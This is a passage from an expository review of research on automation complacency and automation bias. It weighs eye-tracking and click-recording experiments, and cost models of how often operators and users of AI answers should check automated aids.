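Jarvis did not calculate an optimum, so these results don't establish that either pilot looked too seldom. Total viewing time is also a poor guide to the risk of missing something. Mumaw and Billman (2023) point out in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that it does not show when the looks occurred. Forty-eight seconds of viewing could be a half-second look every four seconds, or a few long looks with minutes between them.

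### Too often, until nothing happens

In the experiments with dials and alarms, people looked more at the dials that changed more often and the alarms that failed more often, but the difference was smaller than the simple models recommend. They looked at slow dials and reliable alarms more, relative to faster dials and less reliable alarms, than those models recommend. Moray would call this sceptical if the models were the right standard.

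These findings cannot safely be extended to automation that fails once a year. The best alarm in these experiments still missed a fault every ten minutes. The straight line from the dial experiments, extended to a pointer that never moves, predicts about twelve looks a minute, but the student with the dead dial was making none by the tenth minute. Somewhere between rare events and no events, people seem to go from looking more than they need to hardly looking at all. An operator whose automation has not failed for months is probably more like the student with the dead dial than the students with the slow ones.

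## When eye movements were recorded, were operators looking too seldom?

In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker. They reported in Vincenzi's proceedings that people with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often than anyone else. Whether these people looked too seldom depends on how much a missed fault matters, which the experiment did not specify.

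Bagheri and Jamieson recruited 24 people who had never used the MATB, trained them for ten minutes and gave them four half-hour sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks. They split the participants into four groups of six and used the same two levels of automation reliability as in 1993. Reliability stayed at 87.5% for the constant-high group and at 56.25% for the constant-low group. For the two variable groups, it switched between these levels from block to block, starting high for one group and low for the other. An eye tracker recorded where participants were looking 30 times a second, which gave the average time between looks at the gauges.

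The constant-high group caught a smaller share of the automation's failures than any other group, and left longer gaps between looks. Both differences were clear even with only six people per group. Across all the groups, longer gaps went with poorer detection (a correlation of −0.57), though this partly reflects the difference between the constant-high group and the rest. The informal video observations of 1993 were probably too crude to show the difference in looking.

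One result did not match the 1993 study. In that study, people with constant automation had detected about the same share of failures whether its reliability was high or low. In 2004, the constant-low group detected significantly more than the constant-high group, and looked at the gauges about as often as the variable groups did. This is what we would expect of sensible monitors, but Bagheri and Jamieson called it their most perplexing observation and suspected that some unpublished detail of the 1993 procedure had differed from theirs.

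### Gaps that grew and then shrank

The constant-high group's gaps grew over the first three blocks, then shrank from the fourth block on and drew closer to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, because researchers generally expect complacency to develop during long experience with reliable automation. On that view, the gaps should have kept growing.

The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed overall. Gaps varied significantly from block to block, but this variation did not differ significantly between groups. Judging from the published statistics, the eye tracker produced usable data for only 189 of the 288 blocks that the 24 participants completed. If some people's data were missing from the later blocks, the constant-high group's average gap could have fallen without anyone looking more often.

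The timing suggests another explanation. The gaps began to shrink after the third block, which ended the first session, so participants had just had a break. They had also just rated how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were of doing each task well, and these questions may have reminded them to watch the gauges. An experimenter could test this by giving the questionnaire to only half of the participants.

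Bagheri and Jamieson offered an explanation based on confidence. Participants in the constant-high group were the least confident in their ability to monitor the gauges, although the difference between groups just missed statistical significance. They knew that the automation was imperfect but saw few failures, and nobody told them when they had missed one. They may have suspected that they were missing some and started to look more often. If so, they did not judge the automation only by the failures they noticed.

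Even if the gaps did shrink, this would count only against the idea that complacency builds up with experience. Moray's strict definition has no condition about timing, so an operator who looks too seldom for an hour and then improves still counts as complacent during that hour.

### Compared with an optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson checked whether any operators had looked too seldom by comparing their eye movements with the optimum from *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, which was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds at either level of reliability. They scored each person's monitoring by its expected cost in the model.

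The constant-high group's looking had a higher cost than any other group's, and the difference came from the gauges. Its cost for the gauges was significantly above the optimum, while the variable groups' cost was not. If we accept this optimum, the constant-high group was complacent by Moray's definition. Bagheri and Jamieson resisted that conclusion because the group's looking became more efficient and was comparable to the other groups' by the eighth block. Before then, the group had done worse for about seventy minutes.

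Three of the four groups had an overall cost significantly above the optimum, so the constant-high group was not the only one to divide its attention imperfectly. People in every group looked at the tracking task less than the model's optimum and at the fuel task more. They may have been poor at dividing their attention, or the model may have been wrong about the fuel task. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed evenly spaced looks, but acknowledged that a real operator would look at the fuel more often as a tank approached its limit.

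The tests against the optimum also look more precise than they are, because they appear to treat each block as an independent observation. The constant-high group's 46 observations came from only six people, and someone who tends to look rarely will do so in block after block.

As in 1993, a better argument that the group looked too seldom is that it seems to have gained nothing on the other tasks. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking or fuel management, or in the penalty the model assigned to how they looked at those two tasks.

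With six people per group, however, a modest gain could easily have gone undetected. Where the model's cost curves are nearly flat, the constant-high group could also have given tracking some extra looks without a visible change in cost. Looking less may have spared people some effort too, but nobody measured that. Still, any defense of the constant-high group has to rely on a benefit that did not show up in any of the three tasks.

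### Controllers who missed a conflict

Students learning a simulation may not yet know how to divide their attention, so a similar result from professionals is useful. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions that controllers normally make. An automated aid warned the controllers when two aircraft were on course to come too close together.

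The aid helped controllers when it worked. But it failed to warn properly of one conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less when using the aid.

Operators therefore probably missed failures partly because they looked less, and experience did not prevent this. These eye-movement data are better evidence about attention than a detection rate alone.

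The eye-movement data still do not show that the controllers looked too seldom, because there is no optimum to compare them with. A controller with a good aid ought to look at the radar less, since the aid does part of the searching. Even if all controllers divided their attention perfectly, those who happened to look at the radar less during a failure would be the most likely to miss it. A missed conflict could be catastrophic in real air traffic control, which favours frequent looks, but we don't know whether controllers in the simulation treated it that way.

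### A price for every detection rate

The cost model with random looks shows how easily a choice of costs can excuse or condemn an operator.

Suppose the automation misses two ten-second faults every ten minutes, as it did for the constant-high group. If missing a failure is as bad as making *k* looks, an optimal monitor misses 30/*k* of the failures. So for any detection rate reported below, including the 33% from 1993, some value of *k* makes that rate optimal.

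| Detection rate with two failures in ten minutes | Cost of a miss that makes this optimal | Optimal detection rate at the same cost with seven failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 looks | 74% |
| 33% | 45 looks | 81% |
| 50% | 60 looks | 86% |
| 82% | 167 looks | 95% |
| 95% | 600 looks | 99% |

Critics of the operators are as free as their defenders to choose how bad a miss is compared with the effort of looking. If a miss is as bad as 600 looks, even an operator who catches 82% of the failures is looking too seldom.

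But assuming a particular penalty for a miss also implies a prediction about other conditions. If an operator who catches 33% of failures is behaving optimally with the better automation, which fails twice, she should catch about 81% with the worse automation, which fails seven times. More generally, her miss rate with seven failures should be two-sevenths of her miss rate with two, provided the penalty is high enough to justify looking in both cases. Researchers can test this without knowing the penalty.

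The 1993 results fail the test, but the 2004 results are at least in the right direction.

The prediction also depends on giving every miss the same penalty, which Bagheri and Jamieson's scoring does not do. With a fixed penalty per miss equal to that of 45 looks, the optimal rate in the random-look model is one look about every 25 seconds for the constant-high group and every 6 seconds for the constant-low group.

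These two ways of scoring can lead to opposite conclusions about the same eye movements, so whether the constant-high group was complacent depends largely on how a miss is scored. By Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum, the group looked too seldom at first and then improved. By the random-look model with a penalty of 45 looks for a miss, longer gaps than the other groups' were appropriate, and a group that shortened its gaps to match theirs was becoming sceptical.

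Instead of assuming how bad a miss is relative to a look, an experimenter could infer it from how each participant behaves without automation. Suppose a participant working by hand catches 90% of the sixteen malfunctions in a block. In the random-look model, that is optimal if a miss is as bad as 37.5 looks. If the same ratio holds when the automation is 87.5% reliable, she should catch only 20% of the automation's failures. By the standard implied by her own manual performance, she would be looking too seldom if she caught 5% and too often if she caught 60%.

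This assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at, which an eye tracker could help check. It also assumes that she considers a miss equally bad in both conditions. That is more doubtful, because people may feel less responsible for a fault once a computer is supposed to handle it.

### Same failure rate, different detection

The strongest evidence against Moray's side comes from comparing blocks in which the automation was equally reliable. In their 87.5% reliable blocks, the variable groups had the same displays and other tasks as the constant-high group, and the automation left them the same number of failures to detect, two in ten minutes. Yet the variable groups detected significantly more of them. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded, as the 1993 experimenters had, that the rarity of failures alone cannot explain the constant-high group's poor detection.

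If both groups knew the failure rate and valued a miss equally, they should have looked equally often. Whatever value they placed on a miss, they can't both have been optimal, so either the constant-high group looked too seldom or the variable groups looked too often.

Moray's defenders could reply that people in the variable groups did not know which kind of block they were in. The simulation did not announce the changes, and a monitor who cannot tell two failures per block from seven should plan for the average, which is four and a half. If a miss is as bad as 45 looks, the random-look model then gives these predictions:

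| Group | Failures in the block | Failures the monitor expects | Average time between looks | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 2 | 2 | 25 s | 33% |
| Variable, good block | 2 | 4.5 | 8 s | 70% |
| Variable, poor block | 7 | 4.5 | 8 s | 70% |
| Constant low | 7 | 7 | 6 s | 81% |

This explanation can account for the variable groups' large advantage in the good blocks without assuming that anyone was careless. It also fits the overall eye-tracking results, in which the constant-high group differed from the others, while the constant-low and variable groups looked about equally often.

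The assumption of complete ignorance is too strong, though, because an operator who counts failures can learn something about the current block. Suppose she begins a block thinking that good and poor automation are equally likely, and notices 70% of failures. If she has noticed none after four minutes, the odds are about four to one that the automation is in its good state. She should then look less often for the rest of the block, so her detection rate in good blocks should fall somewhat below 70% but stay above the constant-high group's.

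The results from the poor blocks are harder to reconcile with the reply. An operator who knows that the failure rate is high should look at least as often as one who is unsure, so the constant-low group should have detected at least as many failures as the variable groups. But it detected fewer in 11 of the 12 blocks. The overall difference was not statistically significant, and the blocks are not independent. The same six people made up the constant-low group throughout, so one or two poor monitors could have lowered its average every time. But if the pattern is real, variation in reliability itself improves detection, for some reason other than uncertainty about the failure rate.

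The eye movements could help test the reply. If people in the variable groups could not tell which block they were in, the gaps between their looks should have been about the same in good and poor blocks. If they could tell, the gaps should have lengthened in the good blocks, and they would have had less reason to look more often than the constant-high group. Bagheri and Jamieson compared detection at equal reliability but did not report the same comparison for gaps.

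A more direct experiment would show participants the current failure rate on the screen. If the variable groups kept their advantage in good blocks, not knowing the failure rate could not explain it. If the advantage vanished, the constant-high group's poorer detection would look much more like a sensible response to what its members knew.

### Does trust predict looking?

Many accounts of complacency say that operators look less because they trust the automation. In the 2004 replication, participants rated their trust in it on a ten-point scale after each session, and the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this counted against the idea that the constant-high group monitored badly because it trusted the automation too much.

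The failure to find a difference in trust counts only slightly against the complacency explanation, since by the study's own estimate the test had about a 30% chance of detecting one. Even equal trust would not show that the trust was well placed. If people trust automation that misses seven faults in a block as much as automation that misses two, at least one group has probably misjudged the automation it is supervising.

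Across people and sessions, higher trust went with longer gaps between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and with poorer detection (−0.39). A correlation of 0.34 means trust statistically accounts for about 12% of the variation in gaps, so a trust questionnaire is a poor way to measure how often operators look.

How often operators look may depend on the kind of trust they have in the automation. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that measured trust based on the automation's performance, on how it works, and on what its designers intended it to do. People who trusted its performance more looked less often at the automated monitoring task. The other two kinds of trust showed no such relationship.

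In a later study, *Automation to Autonomy* (2025), Sato, Chancey and Yamani had 75 people do tracking and system monitoring tasks over three sessions. A warning system that was 70% reliable helped with the monitoring. Over the sessions, participants came to trust the system's performance more and looked at the monitoring task less, whether the experimenters described the system as automation or as autonomy.

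The decline is the opposite of what the constant-high group did after its third block, and it is closer to the traditional picture of complacency. But Sato and colleagues give two interpretations that are hard to reconcile. They write that visual sampling "degraded", which implies that people had been looking about often enough at the start. They also suggest that repeated experience can help people match their trust to what the system can do, in which case some of the early looks may have been unnecessary. Practice could also have contributed, if people learned to read the display in fewer looks. It would help to compare the sampling with an optimal rate, which a rise in trust does not provide.

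Trust predicted even less in a study of US Army pilots, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). Seventeen pilots performed four short trials on a version of the MATB that let them switch automation on or off for each task. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust in this system predicted how long they used it, and they used it about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. But higher workload made them more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on.

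However, a pilot can leave the automation on for the whole trial and still check it every few seconds. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the pilots kept monitoring, because their workload ratings did not fall when they used the automation. The researchers recorded eye movements but left them out of this analysis, so the evidence for monitoring is indirect. With only 17 pilots, they could also have missed a modest effect of trust.

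Experiments with drivers have followed trust over longer periods. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), trust in a reliable system rose slightly during the first few drives and then stayed fairly level. When the system failed at the end of the final drive, 19 of the 22 drivers intervened only after they had passed a speed limit sign and were already speeding, and two hit an obstacle. Drivers could evidently still be unprepared for a failure several drives after their trust had stopped rising, though a late intervention does not show that a driver wasn't watching.

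The clearest mismatch between trust and looking appeared in a driving simulator study of 40 people, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). The car drove itself on a motorway while the driver was free to watch videos on a tablet. During each drive of about fifteen minutes, the experimenters asked eight times how much the driver trusted the system at that moment.

The first drive was low-risk and in sunshine. In the second, there was heavy rain, the car occasionally drifted towards the lane marking, and drivers believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. In the second drive, they trusted the automation less, took over more often and watched the road more. Watching more is the right response to higher risk under any of the models that penalise missing a failure. But everyone did the low-risk drive first, so some of the change could have come from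 experience with the simulator. The second drive also combined several kinds of risk, so we can't tell whether people responded to a greater chance of failure or to a greater potential loss.

In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers watched more as soon as a swerve began, and their trust fell. Ebinger and colleagues had expected both to return to normal gradually. Trust did, but monitoring dropped back as soon as the swerve ended.

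A driver who has just learned that the car can leave its lane has reason to expect it to happen again, and so to watch the road more closely for a while. The drivers' trust ratings suggest that they had learned this. They may have gone back to looking at their videos because they thought they would notice another swerve without watching for it, or because they did not act on their doubts. In either case, their trust ratings would have made them seem more attentive to the road than they were.

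## Do people check an automated aid's advice as much as they should?

People who use an automated decision aid often accept its advice without looking at all the evidence that would show whether it is right. Experimenters can measure this precisely by hiding each piece of evidence behind a mouse click, so that the computer records what the user opened before accepting the advice. They can also list in advance the evidence that would confirm or refute each piece of advice. Researchers can agree on such a list much more easily than on how many times per minute someone should look at a gauge.

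Psychologists call it automation bias when a user relies on an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. It can lead to an omission error, in which the aid fails to report a problem and the user misses it too, or to a commission error, in which the user follows wrong advice.

### Cross-checking a simulated life-support system

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied both errors with a simulated spacecraft. The participant supervises five automatic subsystems that control the cabin's air. Occasionally a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, and an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. To check the diagnosis, the participant can click on tank levels, flow meters and graphs of the past four minutes, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the participant must write down a reading every minute and respond quickly to a symbol that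 appears at random.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation in an experiment published in 2008. For each diagnosis, they listed the parameters needed to verify it, then measured the share that each participant opened before ordering the repair. They told one group that the aid might fail, and let the other group experience wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked more thoroughly, but neither group opened all of the parameters. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it.

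In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied missed alarms. They warned all 23 engineering students that the aid could fail. In training, the aid reported all ten faults to one group but only eight of the ten to the other. During the 100-minute test, it raised no alarm for two faults and misdiagnosed the last of the fourteen.

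While no alarm was on, students who had experienced missed alarms opened 19 displays a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only heard that failures were possible. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms let the fault become critical, compared with 80% of the others. The second time, 18% and 22% did, so the others seem to have learned from one missed alarm what they had not learned in training.

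Students who caught the first unreported fault had not opened significantly more displays than those who missed it, but the groups were too small to settle whether more clicking prevented omission errors (the percentages match 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10). Even the less active group opened a display about every four seconds, which is hard to call neglect. An optimal (eutactic) monitor would also have clicked more after seeing the aid miss two faults in ten than after seeing it miss none.

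The experimenters compared the parameters students opened with a list of those needed to check each diagnosis. Students opened 60% of the necessary parameters, with no difference between the groups, and 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who rejected it had opened 89% of the necessary parameters for earlier diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who followed it. So students who checked less made more errors, although some followed the wrong diagnosis after opening everything they needed.

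Experience with missed alarms made students look harder for unreported faults, but it did not make them check diagnoses more. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues mention, wrong diagnoses during training led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to look around more when there was no alarm. It seems sensible to adjust checking to the kind of error experienced, since an aid can miss faults and still correctly diagnose the ones it detects. By contrast, participants in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues gave roughly equal attention to displays that differed in reliability.

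### How much does one failure teach?

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied 88 students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. All 88 then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the aid made a final mistake.

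Only 4.5% of the students who had seen the aid make an early mistake followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of the others. In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, students who had seen the early mistake opened 97.4% of the parameters they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. *Misuse of automation* does not explain why both figures are so far above the 60% in the companion experiment. The skill test and the instruction to check every diagnosis may have raised them.

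A long run of correct advice did not make these students check less. Their trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks if they had seen no mistakes, but their checking did not change significantly. They were also no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5.

A monitor who weighed the effort of checking against the harm of a wrong repair might well have checked less as the session went on. If she began with no idea how accurate the aid was, the chance that its next diagnosis was wrong would be about 14% after five correct diagnoses in a row and about 4.5% after twenty. (Laplace's rule of succession gives this chance as 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* straight successes.) After an early mistake followed by twenty correct diagnoses, the chance would be 8.7%, so she would also have reason to check more after a mistake. The students did adjust to the early mistake.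 They may have ignored the run of successes because the experimenters had told them to check every time, or because they thought a wrong repair was bad enough to justify full checking throughout the session.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments support that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since a few people still followed wrong advice after experiencing a failure. But the fall from 20.4% to 4.5% is a large benefit from one staged mistake, which an instructor could easily arrange.

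### When checking everything is too much

Bahner and her colleagues, citing Moray, compared people's clicks with a list of the evidence that would be enough to verify a diagnosis, which they called a normative model. But the list doesn't account for the time and effort of opening each display, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, or the harm from a wrong repair. A participant who opens 60% of the list hasn't fully verified the diagnosis, but she may still have sampled optimally.

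Later authors have blurred the difference between optimal and complete monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites Bahner's work for the idea of comparing a person's monitoring with an "optimal" rate, but the Berlin experimenters compared it with complete monitoring.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. An aid gives a wrong diagnosis one time in twenty. The operator can check five displays, exactly one of which will contradict a wrong diagnosis. She knows from experience that it will be the first display 50% of the time, the second 25%, the third 15%, the fourth 7% and the fifth 3%. She opens them in that order. The table shows her average loss per diagnosis, in units of the effort needed to open one display.

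| Displays opened | Wrong diagnoses caught | Cost if a wrong repair is as bad as 100 looks | Cost if it is as bad as 1,000 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.00 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.50 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 75% | 3.25 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.50 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 97% | 4.15 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.0 |

If a wrong repair is as bad as having to open 100 displays, an operator should open two of the five displays, even though she will miss a quarter of the wrong diagnoses. Opening all five would be as bad for her overall as opening none. The Berlin researchers would score her at 40% for opening two and call her complacent. If a wrong repair is as bad as having to open 1,000 displays, she should open all five, and they would be right to call her complacent for opening only two.

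It is hard to say which column is closer to the experiments. In the simulation, a wrong repair order means at least another minute of controlling the faulty subsystem by hand. If opening and reading a display takes three seconds, a minute is enough time for 20 looks. At that ratio, even the most useful display would not be worth opening when the aid is wrong one time in twenty. A participant who imagined a real crew breathing the air, or who wanted to follow the instructions, would treat a wrong order as far more harmful.

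The example also assumes that one display can expose a wrong diagnosis by itself. As Reichenbach and colleagues explain, the relation between parameters distinguishes similar faults in the simulation, so a participant may need several readings together. If only the full set of five is informative, opening three displays wastes three looks and catches nothing. The operator should then open all five if the benefit outweighs the effort, and otherwise none.

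This is a stronger argument against the operator than the shortfall itself, because when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination, checking just some of them is always wasted effort. That may have happened in the companion experiment, where students who followed the wrong diagnosis had been opening about half the displays they needed, apparently with little benefit. But the 49% average could also come from students who checked some diagnoses fully and others not at all. Students may also have opened some displays for other reasons, such as to control the subsystem by hand.

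### Whose costs count?

In economic models of checking AI output, too, an ideal checker may leave some errors in place. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models firms that screen a language model's answers before users see them. In its numerical example, the language model gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. The cost of screening rises steeply as the firm does more of it, and the best level of effort stops rising when slightly under 2% of answers are still wrong.

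*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can delegate a task to an AI and then choose how carefully to check the result. In its illustrations, the chance of catching an error is 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *s* is the effort spent on checking and *α* is the worker's skill at checking. With *α* equal to 1, one unit of effort catches 67% of errors, two units catch 80% and four catch 89%. No finite effort catches every error, and a rational worker stops when further checking would take more effort than it is worth.

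The answer depends on whether the savings go to the worker or to the employer. If an undetected error harms the employer more than the worker, a worker who checks as much as is best for her will check too little for her employer. Moray has no separate term for this case, since she is eutactic when judged by her own interests and complacent when judged by her employer's. In the model, one remedy is to reward visible checking. A reward that covers a fifth of the cost of checking makes more workers check and reduces the range of cases in which quality suffers, although the benefit varies with the worker's abilities.

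### What an aid gains and loses

A person can make more of one kind of error with an aid and still do better overall. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Half had an aid that reported events and gave instructions for responding to them. It did not report 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

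Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not mention, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid, thinking it reported about 81% of events when it reported 94%. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.67 compared with 83.68 for students without it.

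With the aid, they made about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the events where it failed. On these figures, the aid was worth having unless an error on one of those events was more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary error. An aircraft designer might well consider such errors that much worse if the aid tends to fail in unusual and dangerous situations.

But this only shows that using the aid was better than not having it. The students could have used the aid and also read the gauges, which were in plain view. They seem to have gained little by not reading them. They did not track the target significantly better than the students without the aid, and they found the tasks just as difficult and said they had tried just as hard. It is therefore hard to argue that they saved their effort for something else.

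### Accountability

If people check too little because they do not care enough about errors, holding them accountable for their performance should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 2000. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors with an automated aid than students who did not.

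The results for pilots are less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel responsible for an aircraft.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the experimenters did not assign that feeling, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in the 2000 experiment.

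Accountability may matter most when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountable students presumably checked the worse aid more or relied on it less.

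None of this proves that people without accountability had been checking too little. Accountability makes an error worse for participants, who may have to explain it to somebody, so checking more can be the right response even if, as a critic would say, they could have done so all along. In the example with five displays, if a wrong repair becomes as bad as 1,000 looks instead of 100, the optimal number of displays to open rises from two to five, so an operator who opened two before and five afterwards would have been right both times.

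So both sides predict that accountability will increase checking. To test which is right, an experimenter would have to set the costs in money, such as by charging two cents to open a display and deducting a dollar for a wrong repair. If participants opened too few displays at both low and high stakes, they would be complacent in Moray's sense. If they opened about the right number at both, their response to accountability would be evidence of good judgement.

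### Do people check AI more when it is wrong?

People who can't check every answer should check the ones most likely to be wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested whether people do this with answers from a language model. The experimenters varied how the system displayed its uncertainty and recorded whether participants clicked source links or searched the web.

When participants were not shown how uncertain an answer was, they did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Marking the uncertainty of individual pieces of text did not help. When participants saw an uncertainty rating for the whole answer, they reported searching the web for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. When they saw the uncertainty of the relations stated in the answer, they clicked links for 20% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones.

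Without a display, checking right and wrong answers equally often may have been the best people could do, since a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one. The displays made their checking more selective, but many wrong answers still went unchecked. Again, whether people checked too little depends on how the effort of a search compares with the harm of a wrong answer.

People can also rely on AI by answering questions when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could not consult an AI declined to answer 36% of the time in the first study and 44% in a replication, and those who could consult one declined much less often. However, a wrong answer in those studies was penalized no more than declining to answer. A further study asked 812 people six difficult questions about films,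 varying both the AI advice and the financial stakes, and the effect persisted when participants were paid for accuracy. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one wins, people should answer only when they are more likely than not to be right. Access to a good AI will often make them that likely to be right, so giving more answers is not in itself over-reliance.

### Paid fact-checkers

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, came closer to a cost-benefit test by paying participants for accuracy. In July 2024, they had 1,501 Americans each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Beside each statement, participants saw a probability that it was true. The experimenters had derived these probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and adjusted them so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true. Participants could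 look things up and were given a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and giving accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

Participants reported using outside sources for 63.7% of statements and spent an average of 47 seconds per statement. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it rated a statement 50% likely to be true. An ideal checker would also spend less time on cases where the AI was more likely to be right, so this difference is not necessarily a sign of complacency.

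All this effort hardly improved their accuracy. They judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have got 73.3% right by copying the AI's verdict each time. The difference is worth about two cents in bonuses over 30 statements, which took them 23 minutes. (This leaves out the $20 lottery.)

The average combines a gain on some statements with a loss on others. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement and research added 12 percentage points, or about 4 cents per statement. When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants did worse than they would have done by following it.

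People who do worse after checking may have weighed the evidence badly rather than checked too much. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would do at least as well with more of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to what they had found or believed themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. This overconfidence was greatest among people who had not used outside sources, so telling participants to skip the research might have made their judgement worse.

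Agarwal and colleagues judged participants by their accuracy and did not account for the time they spent. By that standard, participants should have followed the AI when it was confident and used their own judgement when it was not. Accounting for time would further weaken the case for checking confident answers, at least for people who weigh the evidence as these participants did. Unlike the students in the Berlin simulation, they knew how reliable each piece of advice was and saw the correct answer after every judgement. They erred mostly by trusting the aid too little relative to themselves.

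The right amount of checking also changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used the 2024 results to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, supplied the probabilities instead. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

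## Can an operator look often enough and still miss the failure?

An operator can look straight at a failing gauge and not respond to it. Neither side's main explanation covers such a miss. A complacent monitor, in Moray's strict sense, misses failures because she looks too seldom, while a eutactic monitor misses the ones that come and go between her looks. If the volunteer's eyes were on the pointer while it was out of range, her miss had another cause.

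If operators often look at a failure without noticing it, telling them to look more often will help less than their critics hope. Moray's defenders would also have to accept that an operator could look at the optimal rate and still monitor badly. Eye-tracking evidence would be less decisive too, because it shows where operators look but not what they take in.

### Gauges drawn over the tracking task

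Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had found that moving the gauges to the middle of the screen did not improve monitoring. In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman went further and laid the gauges over the tracking task, so that anyone following the marker was already looking at the pointers. People still detected fewer malfunctions with automation than when they monitored the gauges by hand.

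Clutter alone is unlikely to explain the misses, because people who monitored by hand also had to read overlapping displays. But someone can follow a marker without judging whether a pointer drawn across it has strayed. People may also have noticed the pointer and not pressed the key, as Farrell and Lewandowsky's model of unlearned responses would predict. The experiment makes it hard to attribute the misses to where people were looking, but it does not show what caused them.

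Professionals can make the same kind of error. In a simulator study mentioned in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and then acted as if the system were in a different mode.

### Students who opened all the evidence

Manzey and colleagues found more direct evidence with the simulated life-support system, in which users click to open each reading. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults. Of these, 14 worked by hand and 42 had an automated aid. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

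Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so people with this training could interpret the evidence.

The students with the aid had been checking well, judging by their clicks. While the aid was right, they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed. They opened fewer readings over time, but the drop was only in readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues call an optimization of information sampling. But 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

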